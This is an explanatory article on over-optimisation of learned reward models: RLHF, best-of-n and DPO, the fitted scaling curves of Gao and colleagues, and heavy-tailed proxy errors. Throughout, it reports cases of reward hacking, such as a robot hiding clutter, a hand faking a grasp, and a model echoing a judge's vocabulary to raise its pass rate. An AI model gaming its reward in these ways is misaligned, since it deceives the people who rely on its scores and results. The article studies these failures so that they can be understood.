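# Over-optimisation of learned objectives in multi-agent and human-facing systems

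## What it means to optimise a learned objective too hard

Over-optimisation occurs when a system optimises a measurable stand-in for a goal so strongly that it does worse at the goal itself. It matters in machine learning because developers can seldom express what they want from an AI system in a form that a computer can maximise. Instead, they train the system to increase something measurable, such as ratings, clicks or test scores. This often works well at first, but with enough training the score can keep rising while the result gets worse.

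The developers of a public question-answering assistant want its answers to be correct and useful to the people who ask. This is the true objective, but nobody can measure it directly for every answer. The developers can instead collect people's ratings of a sample of answers and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which scores an answer to a question by predicting how highly people would rate it. This score is the proxy objective, or proxy. It is a learned objective because the developers fit it to data rather than writing it by hand. The policy is the assistant itself, seen as a rule that assigns a probability to every answer it might give. Optimisation pressure is how strongly training or selection pushes the policy towards high scores.

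A proxy can differ from the true objective even without a reward model. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot whose owner wants everything put back where it belongs. If its reward depends on how little clutter is visible, the robot can earn that reward by hiding things under tables and in the wrong cabinets.

### From ratings to a trained assistant

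The usual procedure for the assistant is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) describes it in three steps for a model that summarises Reddit posts.

Developers first show a rater two answers to the same question and ask which is better. Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 comparisons of this kind. Such judgements are noisy even with careful raters. In a subset of the study's tasks, the raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

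The developers then fit the reward model. They assume that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two scores, an assumption that statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A one-point lead corresponds to a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a two-point lead to an 88% chance. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) over all the pairs. The formula uses only differences between scores, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary.

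The last step is to maximise the score. In reinforcement learning, the policy produces an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. This cycle repeats throughout training. Best-of-n sampling needs no retraining. The policy produces n answers, the reward model scores them all, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. More training steps or a larger n increase the optimisation pressure.

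Both methods move the policy away from where it started, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far. For a starting policy π₀ and a new policy π, it is the average of log(π(answer) / π₀(answer)) over answers drawn from π, measured in nats. An unchanged policy has a divergence of zero. If the new policy never gives the answers that held half of the starting probability, and keeps the rest in proportion, the divergence is log 2, or about 0.7 nats. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the divergence for best-of-n as log n − (n − 1)/n. Four draws give about 0.6 nats, a thousand about 6, and 60,000 only about 10. Reinforcement learning can move the policy much further, and one of the summarisers that Stiennon and colleagues trained had a divergence of about 250 nats.

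Developers often hold the policy back with a penalty. For a question x and an answer y they maximise

r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

where β sets the price of each nat. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It deters the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps outputs close to those that the reward model saw during its own training. Distance is a rough guide all the same: Gao and colleagues point out that a very small but well-targeted change can alter a policy's behaviour substantially.

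### Three ways the true result can respond

More optimisation pressure can first help and then hurt, as a small calculation shows. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a model with three possible outputs, two ordinary ones with a probability of 49% each and a rare one with 2%. A flawed reward gives the rare output the top score. Suppose the ordinary outputs are a good answer and a mediocre one, and the rare output is a confident wrong answer. Suppose also that their true worth is 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and that the reward model scores them 0.8, 0.4 and 1.0. (These values are illustrative and do not come from the paper.) Best-of-n then gives the following averages.

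| Answers drawn (n) | Chance that the user sees the wrong answer | Average proxy score | Average true worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| 16 | 28% | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.97 | 0.21 |

Among ordinary answers, this reward model correctly ranks good above mediocre. The first few draws help because they make it unlikely that the user gets the mediocre answer. True worth is highest at four draws. After that, almost all the remaining gain in score comes from drawing the wrong answer more often.

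The effect of extra draws depends on how the reward model ranks the answers. If it ranked the wrong answer last, extra draws would never do harm. If it still ranked the wrong answer first and also ranked mediocre above good, the second draw would already lower the true worth from 0.69 to 0.58.

These outcomes correspond to three patterns. The mildest is a shortfall: the true result improves, but by less than the proxy. Some shortfall is to be expected whenever scores contain errors, because picking the highest score tends to pick an answer whose score is too generous. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is typically someone who has overestimated what the item is worth. Users are still better off than they were before, just not by as much as the score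 suggests. (The comparison needs a common scale, since a reward model's raw points have no fixed meaning.)

The table shows a peak and decline, in which the true result at first rises with the proxy, then falls while the proxy keeps rising. Only this pattern is over-optimisation in the strict sense, because some amount of optimisation would have been right. In a decline from the start, optimising the proxy at all makes the true result worse, so optimising less only limits the damage and the developers need a different proxy.

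Published definitions of over-optimisation differ on whether the true result must get worse. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, count a metric as over-optimised once further optimisation is "ineffective or harmful", which includes cases where the true result has merely stopped improving. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) requires that a higher proxy reward strictly lowers the true one. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, turns this into a test of whether the proxy rises from one training step to the next while an independent measure of the task falls. A task measure that declines from the start of training would also pass this test, so distinguishing that case from over-optimisation requires checking whether the measure improved first.

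Khalaf and colleagues distinguish several ways the true reward can change as a proxy is optimised harder. They use "hacking" only for a rise followed by a fall, and call the turning point the hacking threshold. They treat immediate decline as a separate case, and also allow for a true reward that falls first and recovers later. Under some simplifying assumptions, they prove that with best-of-n the true reward either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. Knowing that a proxy is imperfect is not enough to tell which of these will happen. Wahi gives a simple example in which the proxy equals the true reward plus a constant. It scores every answer wrongly but still ranks them all correctly, so optimising it does no harm.

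A single before-and-after comparison is therefore weak evidence. Someone who measured the toy assistant at one draw and again at sixteen would find 0.69 and 0.68, and might conclude that selection had made no difference, when quality had risen by a sixth and then fallen back. Telling the patterns apart requires measuring the true result at several levels of optimisation pressure, starting from none.

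### Reward hacking and Goodhart's law

Reward hacking means scoring well on a proxy in a way that defeats its purpose. It overlaps with over-optimisation, but reward hacking refers to how the system gets its score, while over-optimisation refers to what happens to the true result as optimisation pressure increases. Wahi reports a case from a production system in which an automated judge graded a model's explanations of the defects it had found. A revised prompt made the model adopt the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the precision with which the model identified defects did not change. This is reward hacking, but it isn't over-optimisation in the strict sense because the measured result did not fall.

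*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives one formal definition of reward hacking. A proxy reward is hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward. Suppose a robot should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important. A reward for cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable even though it omits the kitchen, because no plan for the day scores higher on it than another plan while being truly worse. A reward for cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both of the other rooms. The paper also proves that, across all policies, including those that act at random, a proxy can be unhackable only if it or the true reward is constant. Practically every useful proxy is therefore hackable in principle, but the proof does not show whether a given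 training run will find a policy that scores higher on the proxy and lower on the true reward. Skalse and colleagues call their definition conservative.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) requires a proxy to correlate with the true reward under the starting policy, and defines reward hacking as optimising the proxy in a way that leaves the true reward lower than it was at the start. This threshold comes later than the peak. In the table's example, true worth begins to decline with the fifth draw but does not drop below its starting value until the sixteenth.

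Over-optimisation builds on an older and looser idea, Goodhart's law. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart warned that a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse" when policymakers start using it as a means of control. The social scientist Donald Campbell independently made much the same point about social indicators, and Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, credits him with making it first. The familiar version, that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure, dates from the 1990s. Because a measure can stop being good without anything getting worse, Goodhart's law also covers cases where results merely fall short. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* accordingly describes over-optimisation as an extreme form of the law.

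### Why learned objectives are especially exposed

A reward model is accurate, at best, on answers like the ones its raters compared. Stiennon and colleagues describe this limit in their own reward model, which had limited capacity and was trained on a small amount of data from a fairly narrow range of summaries. It was good within that range, and their larger reward model also agreed with raters about as often as raters agreed with each other on news summaries, which it had not been trained on.

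The policy is trained on its own outputs, and as these change, the reward model has to score text that looks less and less like the comparisons it was trained on. Gao and colleagues use length as an example. Suppose that longer answers were always better among those the raters saw. The reward model may learn to score longer answers higher without limit, because nothing in its data contradicts this. Training then pushes the policy towards longer answers, past the point where longer is better, and the reward model keeps giving them higher scores. The summarising project had a milder form of this bias. When people improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

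Heavy optimisation can produce very strange outputs. When Stiennon and colleagues optimised summaries too far against an early reward model, true quality rose and then fell, and the model's scores eventually became negatively correlated with people's preferences. One Reddit user had written that he was 28 and wanted to learn gymnastics. The over-optimised summary of his post began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" and continued in that style.

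Distance from the data is only part of the explanation. The starting policy already gave the wrong answer in the table a probability of 2%, and selection picked it out. Wahi argues more generally that a proxy can have large errors close to the starting policy, and that optimisation exploits them by concentrating probability on the outputs where they occur. Rarity still matters, because an output that appears in two of every hundred answers will seldom appear in the comparisons, which leaves the reward model little data from which to learn that it is bad. Good average accuracy on held-out comparisons therefore offers limited reassurance, because the average mostly reflects ordinary answers, while optimisation favours the exceptions that the reward model overrates.

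The example so far has assumed that the standard of judgement is fixed and that only the assistant is optimising. Often neither is true. The scorer may be a person, who can be misled or flattered. Gao and colleagues cite a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it, and they note that their own experiments cannot capture such errors because they use a fixed model in place of human raters. Other agents may also be learning at the same time, each with its own proxy. What scores well for one agent then depends on what the others have learned to do, and it can change even if the scoring rule stays the same.

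## How the true score rises, peaks and falls

Measuring the true score at many levels of optimisation pressure is expensive with human judges, because detecting small differences in quality takes a great many judgements. Gao and colleagues avoided this expense by using a large reward model in place of the judges. Most later studies of over-optimisation in language models use the same design.

### A reward model in place of people

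The gold reward model stands in for people, and its score is defined as the true objective. It is a network of 6 billion parameters from OpenAI's earlier work on InstructGPT, a model trained to follow instructions. Gao and colleagues generated pairs of answers to the same prompts and marked the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They kept 10% of the resulting 100,000 synthetic comparisons for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning, and recorded the gold score along the way. They set the starting policy's average score to zero and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of one.

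One of the test questions was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 answers, a small proxy picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. From 100, it picked a sentence about a tornado. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell to −0.34. Results for single questions vary erratically like this, and the curve is smooth only when averaged over many questions.

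### The two fitted curves

Gao and colleagues describe the average gain in gold score, R, as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β come from fitting the curve to the measurements. A larger α means a steeper initial rise, and a larger β means an earlier and stronger decline. (This β has nothing to do with the price of a nat in the KL penalty.)

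For best-of-n, the divergence depends only on n and equals log n − (n − 1)/n, the formula given earlier. If a share u of all possible answers have a lower proxy score than a given answer, selection multiplies that answer's probability by n·u^(n−1). The divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the selected answers, which is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. The selected answer's u is the highest of n uniform random draws between 0 and 1, so log u averages −1/n, which gives the formula.

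This derivation assumes that the n draws are all different. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024) that the formula is in general only an upper bound on the true divergence. If a model has two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.7 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is accurate when each answer is so improbable that repeats are rare, as one would expect with long free-form text. For the three-answer assistant described earlier, the formula gives 3.6 nats at a hundred draws, but the true value is 3.1.

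The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero. The gain there is α²/(4β), and it returns to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the distance and therefore four times the divergence. With the made-up values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain peaks at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, and returns to zero at d = 5, or 25 nats.

| KL divergence (nats) | Draws needed (n) | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
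| 1 | 6 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 150 | 1.20 |
| 6.25 | 1,400 | 1.25 |
| 9 | 22,000 | 1.20 |
| 16 | 24 million | 0.80 |
| 25 | 200 billion | 0 |

The top of this curve is nearly flat, and any divergence between 4 and 9 nats keeps at least 96% of the maximum gain. Reaching the falling side takes a very large number of draws, n, because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. In this example, someone who stopped at a few hundred draws would see only improvement.

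For reinforcement learning, the peak is at log d = α/β − 1. The gain falls to zero when d is e times as large, which is about 7.4 times the divergence, so the decline is more gradual than with best-of-n. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gain peaks at 7.4 nats and falls to zero at 55. The formula can't be right for very small divergences, because it implies an infinitely steep rise at the start. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this and report that the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated less well.

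Gao and colleagues tested the best-of-n curve on new data, because a curve chosen to fit existing data is weak evidence for a law. They had chosen its form using at most 1,000 draws, and it accurately predicted the gold scores in a later experiment with up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve passed only a weaker test, in which they fitted its constants to small divergences and compared the result with larger ones. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score, which is the score developers can see in ordinary training.

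### What moves the peak

Larger proxy reward models were harder to exploit. Gao and colleagues held the policy at 1.2B parameters and the data at 90,000 comparisons, and found that the constants changed smoothly with the size of the reward model. In reinforcement learning, one value of α fit every size and only β fell as the reward model grew, so the true score peaked later and higher with larger reward models. The trends were regular enough to predict the peak score for a given size.

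More data also helped, but less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave no higher gold score than a single pass, whereas one pass over 8,000 gave a substantially higher one.

A 6B policy started from a higher gold score than a 1.2B one and gained less from optimisation. Their gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence, and the two policies showed almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores, although one might expect a stronger policy to find the proxy's faults sooner. This comparison covers only two sizes.

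The divergence at the peak does not carry over from one method to another. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to reach its peak and to decline from it. Best-of-n picks among answers that the starting policy already gives, while each step of reinforcement learning changes a policy that has already changed, so that the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of that movement has nothing to do with the reward. If training gave every answer the same new opening phrase, the divergence would rise even if neither score changed. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak. A finding that 10 nats is safe for best-of-n therefore says nothing about 10 nats of reinforcement learning. (Within reinforcement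 learning, a KL penalty affected the gold score much as stopping earlier would.)

Developers can also collect fresh comparisons during training and fit a new reward model. Suppose that they do this in k rounds, that each round covers a distance of d/k, and that α and β stay the same. The law for reinforcement learning then becomes

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount to the true score, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four. Gao and colleagues derived this from their law and did not test it.

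### How much the data can support

Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for the effect of data. Ali Aouad, Aymane El Gadarri and Vivek Farias proposed one in September 2026, in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. In their model, the true reward of each possible response is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A share p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. The developers have M comparisons, between pairs that they chose without knowing the rewards, and they may move the policy by at most K nats from a starting policy that ignores reward. The average gain is then at most

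σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The smaller of the two quantities inside the braces sets the limit. If K is smaller, the policy has too little room to use all the information in the comparisons. If the logarithm is smaller, the policy has more room to change than the data can guide.

The proof treats the two limits separately, but both use the fact that the best of N independent draws from a normal distribution exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log N) on average. A policy that may move K nats can do about as well as picking the best of e^K responses, and substituting N = e^K gives σ√(2K). More exactly, an inequality from information theory limits the gain to at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

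The second limit is the number of responses the comparisons cover. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and on average 2pM of these are relevant to a new prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so choosing one of those yields only the average reward. At best, the policy picks the top response among the roughly 2pM relevant ones. This limit holds however the developers train the reward model, and whether or not the labels are noisy.

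More data raises this bound very slowly. With p = 0.1 and 100,000 comparisons, the logarithm is 9.9 and the bound is 4.45σ. With a million comparisons, the logarithm is 12.2 and the bound is 4.94σ, so ten times the data raises the bound by about 11%. Doubling the original bound would take almost 10^18 comparisons. The bound also implies that the room given to the policy should grow only with the logarithm of the data.

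In the formula, the maximum gain stops rising once K exceeds the logarithm, but it does not fall. To show that the bound is nearly attainable, Aouad and colleagues use an ideal proxy, which scores each response at its expected true reward given the comparisons. Such a proxy is right on average about whatever the policy selects, so further optimisation can become useless but can't do harm. Limited data can therefore explain why gains stop, but explaining the decline also requires a reward model that overrates responses about which it has little information.

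In the accompanying experiment, Aouad and colleagues used a 70B-parameter gold model and trained proxies of 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold score at any n. A straight line in √(log M) explained 97 to 99% of the variation in these peaks (the R² statistic) with noise-free labels, and about 95 to 96% with noisy labels.

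These figures are stronger evidence for very slow growth than for the exact formula. For the 0.6B proxy with noise-free labels, √(log M) had an R² of 0.992, but plain log M reached 0.990, and with noisy labels log M fitted slightly better. Growth in proportion to √M or M fitted much worse, with R² values of 0.80 and 0.57. For the larger proxies, √(log M) fitted better than log M when the labels were noise-free. Aouad and colleagues also reweighted the sampled responses to imitate reinforcement learning and found similar results, but they leave actual policy training and human preferences to future work.

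### Training without a separate reward model

Many developers now train the policy on the comparisons directly. The best-known method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). It relies on a mathematical link between rewards and policies: for any reward r, the policy that maximises the reward minus a KL penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y|x)·e^(r/β). Turned round, this means that every policy π has an implicit reward,

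β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

apart from a constant that depends only on the question. DPO puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the policy until the implicit rewards match the raters' choices. It has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit, and the policy produces no new answers during training. One might therefore expect over-optimisation to disappear.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that over-optimisation persists in these algorithms. They trained models of 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B parameters on about 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which penalise errors differently. They tested each method with seven strengths of KL constraint. In place of a gold model, they used GPT-4 to judge how often a new summary beat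 the one in the dataset. For all three methods, this win rate first rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. When the constraint was loose, most runs peaked after only a quarter of the first pass through the data.

The smallest model showed signs of over-optimisation almost immediately. The larger models showed less, and the 6.9B model trained with IPO showed little or none. Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the divergence itself. A quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n law, fitted about equally well. The results therefore confirm the rise and fall but can't establish which of these two formulas describes it.

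This happens because the training objective depends only on the relative probabilities of answers that raters compared, which make up a minuscule part of all possible text. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three answers, in which raters split evenly between the first and the second, and nobody has compared the third with anything. A policy that gives the first two answers a probability of one half each satisfies the objective, but so does a policy that always gives the third. In a small simulated task with a single comparison, all three methods moved substantial probability onto sequences that appeared nowhere in the data. Untested answers need not be bad, and some such movement may be necessary for improvement, but nothing in the objective keeps the policy away from the bad ones.

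Rafailov and colleagues also found this rise and fall for DPO and SLiC with a different model, Gemma2-2b, and a conversation dataset. *RePO* (2025) applies a similar law to a direct method that has no reference policy. Without one, it cannot use KL divergence to measure optimisation pressure, so it uses the average gap in implicit reward between preferred and rejected answers.

### Falls and plateaus in later experiments

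Independent groups have reproduced the decline under reinforcement learning with openly available models. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used a 1.4B policy, proxies of up to 1.3B and a 7B gold model trained on human preferences. The gold score rose and then fell, as Gao and colleagues had found. Asked for the airport closest to Seattle, one policy trained against a single reward model named the right one and then kept repeating that it was a major hub. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports the same rise and fall in another model family, with a 1.3B proxy and a 6.7B gold model.

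Best-of-n gave a less clear result. Coste and colleagues went up to 12,500 draws, or about 8.4 nats, and found the decline hard to see when the proxy's training labels had no errors. It became visible when they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. This is consistent with the fitted curve, which can start to fall only after more draws than a laboratory can practically evaluate. Evaluating 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts took about 700 hours on a high-end graphics processor.

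Under Khalaf and colleagues' theorem, the true reward need not rise and then fall. It can also move in one direction throughout, and even where a peak exists, it may be out of practical reach. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes improvement followed by decline as inevitable for a broad class of methods like best-of-n, which is too strong as a general statement.

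The newest experiments contain both patterns. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories. Each policy repeatedly wrote two new stories, a proxy judge chose the better one, and DPO updated the policy on that choice. The judges were language models. Some answered at once, and others wrote out their reasoning first. A 32B gold judge compared the resulting policies and gave them Elo ratings, as in chess.

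With a 4B policy and a 4B reasoning judge, the gold rating climbed to 803 and then dropped to 501 by the end of the run. On the usual Elo scale, the final policy would lose to the version from the peak about 85% of the time. Most runs declined less. Over eight matched settings, the rating fell from its peak by an average of 130 points with reasoning judges and 60 with judges that answered immediately, against peaks of between 1,000 and 1,750 points. The six highest-rated combinations all peaked in the last 40 of about 460 steps. It is unclear from these ratings whether those runs had reached a plateau or would have declined with more training.

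Policy size had a different effect here than in the 2022 experiments. With reasoning judges, the 8B policy peaked around step 130 and the 4B policy around step 320, while the two smallest peaked near the end of training. Raychev and colleagues suggest that larger policies may exploit a judge's weaknesses sooner, although they did not identify the mechanism. Their result does not directly contradict Gao and colleagues, who compared peaks by divergence rather than training step.

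A reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons has been a poor predictor of where the true score will peak. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that two reward models with equal test error are equally robust. Among the reward models that Coste and colleagues trained, however, only the one with the highest error showed no over-optimisation. In the story-writing experiments, the reasoning judges were more accurate on existing stories but led to a lower peak in seven of eight settings.

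### What a gold model cannot show

In all these experiments, the "true" score comes from another model, the gold model. A fall in the gold score shows that the proxy's scores and the gold model's have diverged, but not that the gold model is right. In the question about holes and water, for example, the answer that the proxy scored highest out of 30,000 was a sentence about a pothole that lets water in and damages passing vehicles. The gold model gave it 0.55, more than it gave "A sponge".

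Gao and colleagues' gold model was also more consistent than human judges, who disagree with one another, because it always labelled the higher-scoring answer as preferred. It shared its basic design with the proxies, and the researchers warn that correlation between reward models could keep their results from carrying over to real settings. If gold and proxy overrate the same answers, the gold score could level off or keep rising while people see the quality fall. The researchers also expected their policies to be too weak to manipulate a proxy actively, and they caution that the fitted laws may break down for systems that can.

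People judged the over-optimised Reddit summaries of Stiennon and colleagues, and quality also rose and then fell, so synthetic judges alone do not explain the rise and fall. The exact curves have less support, because the fitted constants and the position of the peak come from model-generated scores.

Raychev and colleagues are unusually explicit about this limit. Their gold judge learned from votes on human-written Reddit stories, and agreed with 79% of those votes on stories it had not seen. Nobody checked whether it still agreed with readers once the policies had changed the style of the stories. A different model also judged a sample of the best outputs. Policies trained by judges that answered immediately won only 42 of 80 comparisons against policies trained by reasoning judges, too few to confirm the advantage they had under the gold judge. In one setting where the gold judge rated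 these policies higher, 94% of their stories began with the same line.

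## Why a proxy fails when it is pushed to extremes

The fitted curves describe how the true score rises and falls, but they don't explain why. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms by which optimisation can break the link between a proxy and its goal. Some can only make the true result fall short of the proxy, while others can leave it worse than it was before optimisation.

### Four mechanisms

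Regressional failure comes from noise. A college that admits the applicants with the highest exam marks selects partly for ability and partly for luck on the day, so its new students will tend to score lower on a second exam. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this failure unavoidable with any inexact measure.

Extremal failure occurs when optimisation reaches a region where the usual relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Wind gauges, for example, may read too low in winds beyond their design limits. Someone who had learned in ordinary weather how much damage to expect at each reading would then underestimate the damage from a storm. A proxy can also fail at extremes because it is too simple, as with the reward model that gave longer answers higher scores without limit.

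In causal failure, the intervention changes the relationship between the proxy and the goal. A planner may use an accurate map of wind speeds to decide where to put windmills, but many windmills will slow the wind and make the map wrong. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe a teacher who alters students' grades, which changes the measure but not what the students have learned.

Adversarial failure requires another agent with goals of its own. The standard story, which may not be true, is that the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and that people bred cobras to collect it. The country ended up with more cobras than before. (Systems in which several agents learn at once have further versions of this problem, which a later section covers.)

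These mechanisms often occur together. Only the regressional one is simple enough to work out exactly.

### What noise alone can do

Suppose that the proxy score of an answer is M = V + X, where V is its true value and X is an error that has nothing to do with V. If both follow normal distributions with mean zero and standard deviations σ_V and σ_X, the average true value of answers with a score of m is

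E[V | M = m] = m · σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_X²)

With equal variances, this is m/2, so half of any gain in the proxy is real. The same result follows from symmetry, because V and X have identical distributions and each therefore accounts for half of their sum on average.

If a developer keeps the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers, and the true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1, the winner's score averages about 4.6, of which 2.3 is true value and 2.3 is error. With a perfect measure, the developer would have chosen an answer with an average true value of 3.2. With a million answers, the winner's true value under the noisy measure rises to about 3.4. If the errors had nine times the variance of the true values, only a tenth of the gain in score would be real. But the fraction in the formula is always positive, so when the noise is normal and independent, a higher score always means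 a higher true value on average.

Part of this conclusion holds for independent errors with any distribution. A good answer needs a smaller upward error than a bad one to reach a given score, so any cut-off lets through at least as large a share of the good answers as of the bad ones. Selecting on such a proxy therefore can't push the average true value below its starting level. However, as the cut-off rises, the average can rise and then fall back to that level, depending on how often very large errors occur.

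### Errors with heavy tails

A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so extreme values are rare but not negligible. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies what happens when a proxy's errors are heavy-tailed and the true values aren't.

In a simple example with made-up numbers, half of all answers are good, with a true value of +1, and half are bad, with a true value of −1. The proxy score is the true value plus an error, and the system accepts only answers that score above a threshold t. A good answer therefore needs an error above t − 1, and a bad one needs an error above t + 1. The table compares standard normal errors with heavy-tailed errors, for which the chance of an error above x is 1/(2x³) when x is at least 1.

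| Threshold | Good answers among those accepted, normal errors | Good answers among those accepted, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 99.2% | 96.4% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 88.9% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 64.6% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 51.5% |

With normal errors, an error of 11 is so much rarer than one of 9 that nearly every answer that scores above 10 is good. With heavy-tailed errors, an error of 11 is only about half as likely as one of 9. In that case, an answer that scores above 100 does so because of an enormous error, and its quality makes almost no difference.

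Kwa and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They assume that the error is independent of the true value and meets a condition slightly stronger than having a heavy tail, and that the true value's tail is lighter than the error's by a sufficient margin. Under these assumptions, the average true value of accepted answers returns to its level before selection as the threshold rises. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", although the average ends up no lower than it started. If the error's tail instead shrinks faster than any exponential and the true value has no upper limit, the average grows without limit as the threshold rises.

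Heavy tails also undermine the KL penalty, because a policy can barely move from its starting point and still exploit errors in the proxy. In the example with heavy-tailed errors, the starting policy gives an answer with a score above 1,000 about once in two billion attempts. A new policy that does this once in a thousand attempts, and otherwise behaves as before, has a divergence of about 0.014 nats and an average score 1.5 points higher. If it instead gives answers with scores above a million once in ten thousand attempts, the average rises by 150 points with a divergence of only 0.003 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that, for any heavy-tailed proxy and any KL limit above zero, some policy within the limit achieves an arbitrarily high average proxy score. If the true value has a light tail, its average hardly changes when the divergence is this small.

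The penalty works much better when the errors are light-tailed. The policy that maximises reward minus the KL penalty weights each answer by e^(r/β), as in the derivation of DPO. If r = V + X, the weight is e^(V/β) · e^(X/β). When V and X are independent, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of V, so the true value rises exactly as it would with a perfect proxy at the same β, and the errors only add to the KL divergence. This requires e^(X/β) to have a finite average, which it does for normal errors but not for heavy-tailed ones.

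These theorems show that bad policies exist within the KL limit, but not that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues think that, under an ordinary KL penalty, training would more likely increase both the reward and the divergence, and possibly the true value too. They think training is more likely to find a bad policy when developers hold the divergence at a fixed target. A bounded reward rules out this failure, but where real outcomes have heavy tails, as in share trading, it would also remove the incentive to account for huge gains and losses.

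### What real reward models look like

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The smaller model's scores looked roughly normally distributed, as did Starling's scores for the Llama texts. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

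Random samples rarely include extreme scores, so the researchers also searched directly for high-scoring token sequences. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for the chat model, but was extremely improbable under that model. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would diverge from the chat model by more than 13 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. Ordinary selection raises the reward far more for the same divergence.

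This is fair evidence that these two models do not fail through heavy tails. It isn't conclusive, because the search covered a tiny part of more than 10^2000 possible sequences, and because the researchers measured the distribution of scores rather than of errors. It also leaves a puzzle. With light tails and independent errors, the true score shouldn't decline, yet Gao and colleagues saw it decline repeatedly. Kwa and colleagues think the likeliest explanation is that real errors depend on quality: the features that earn an undeserved score are often ones that people dislike. (They also allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.)

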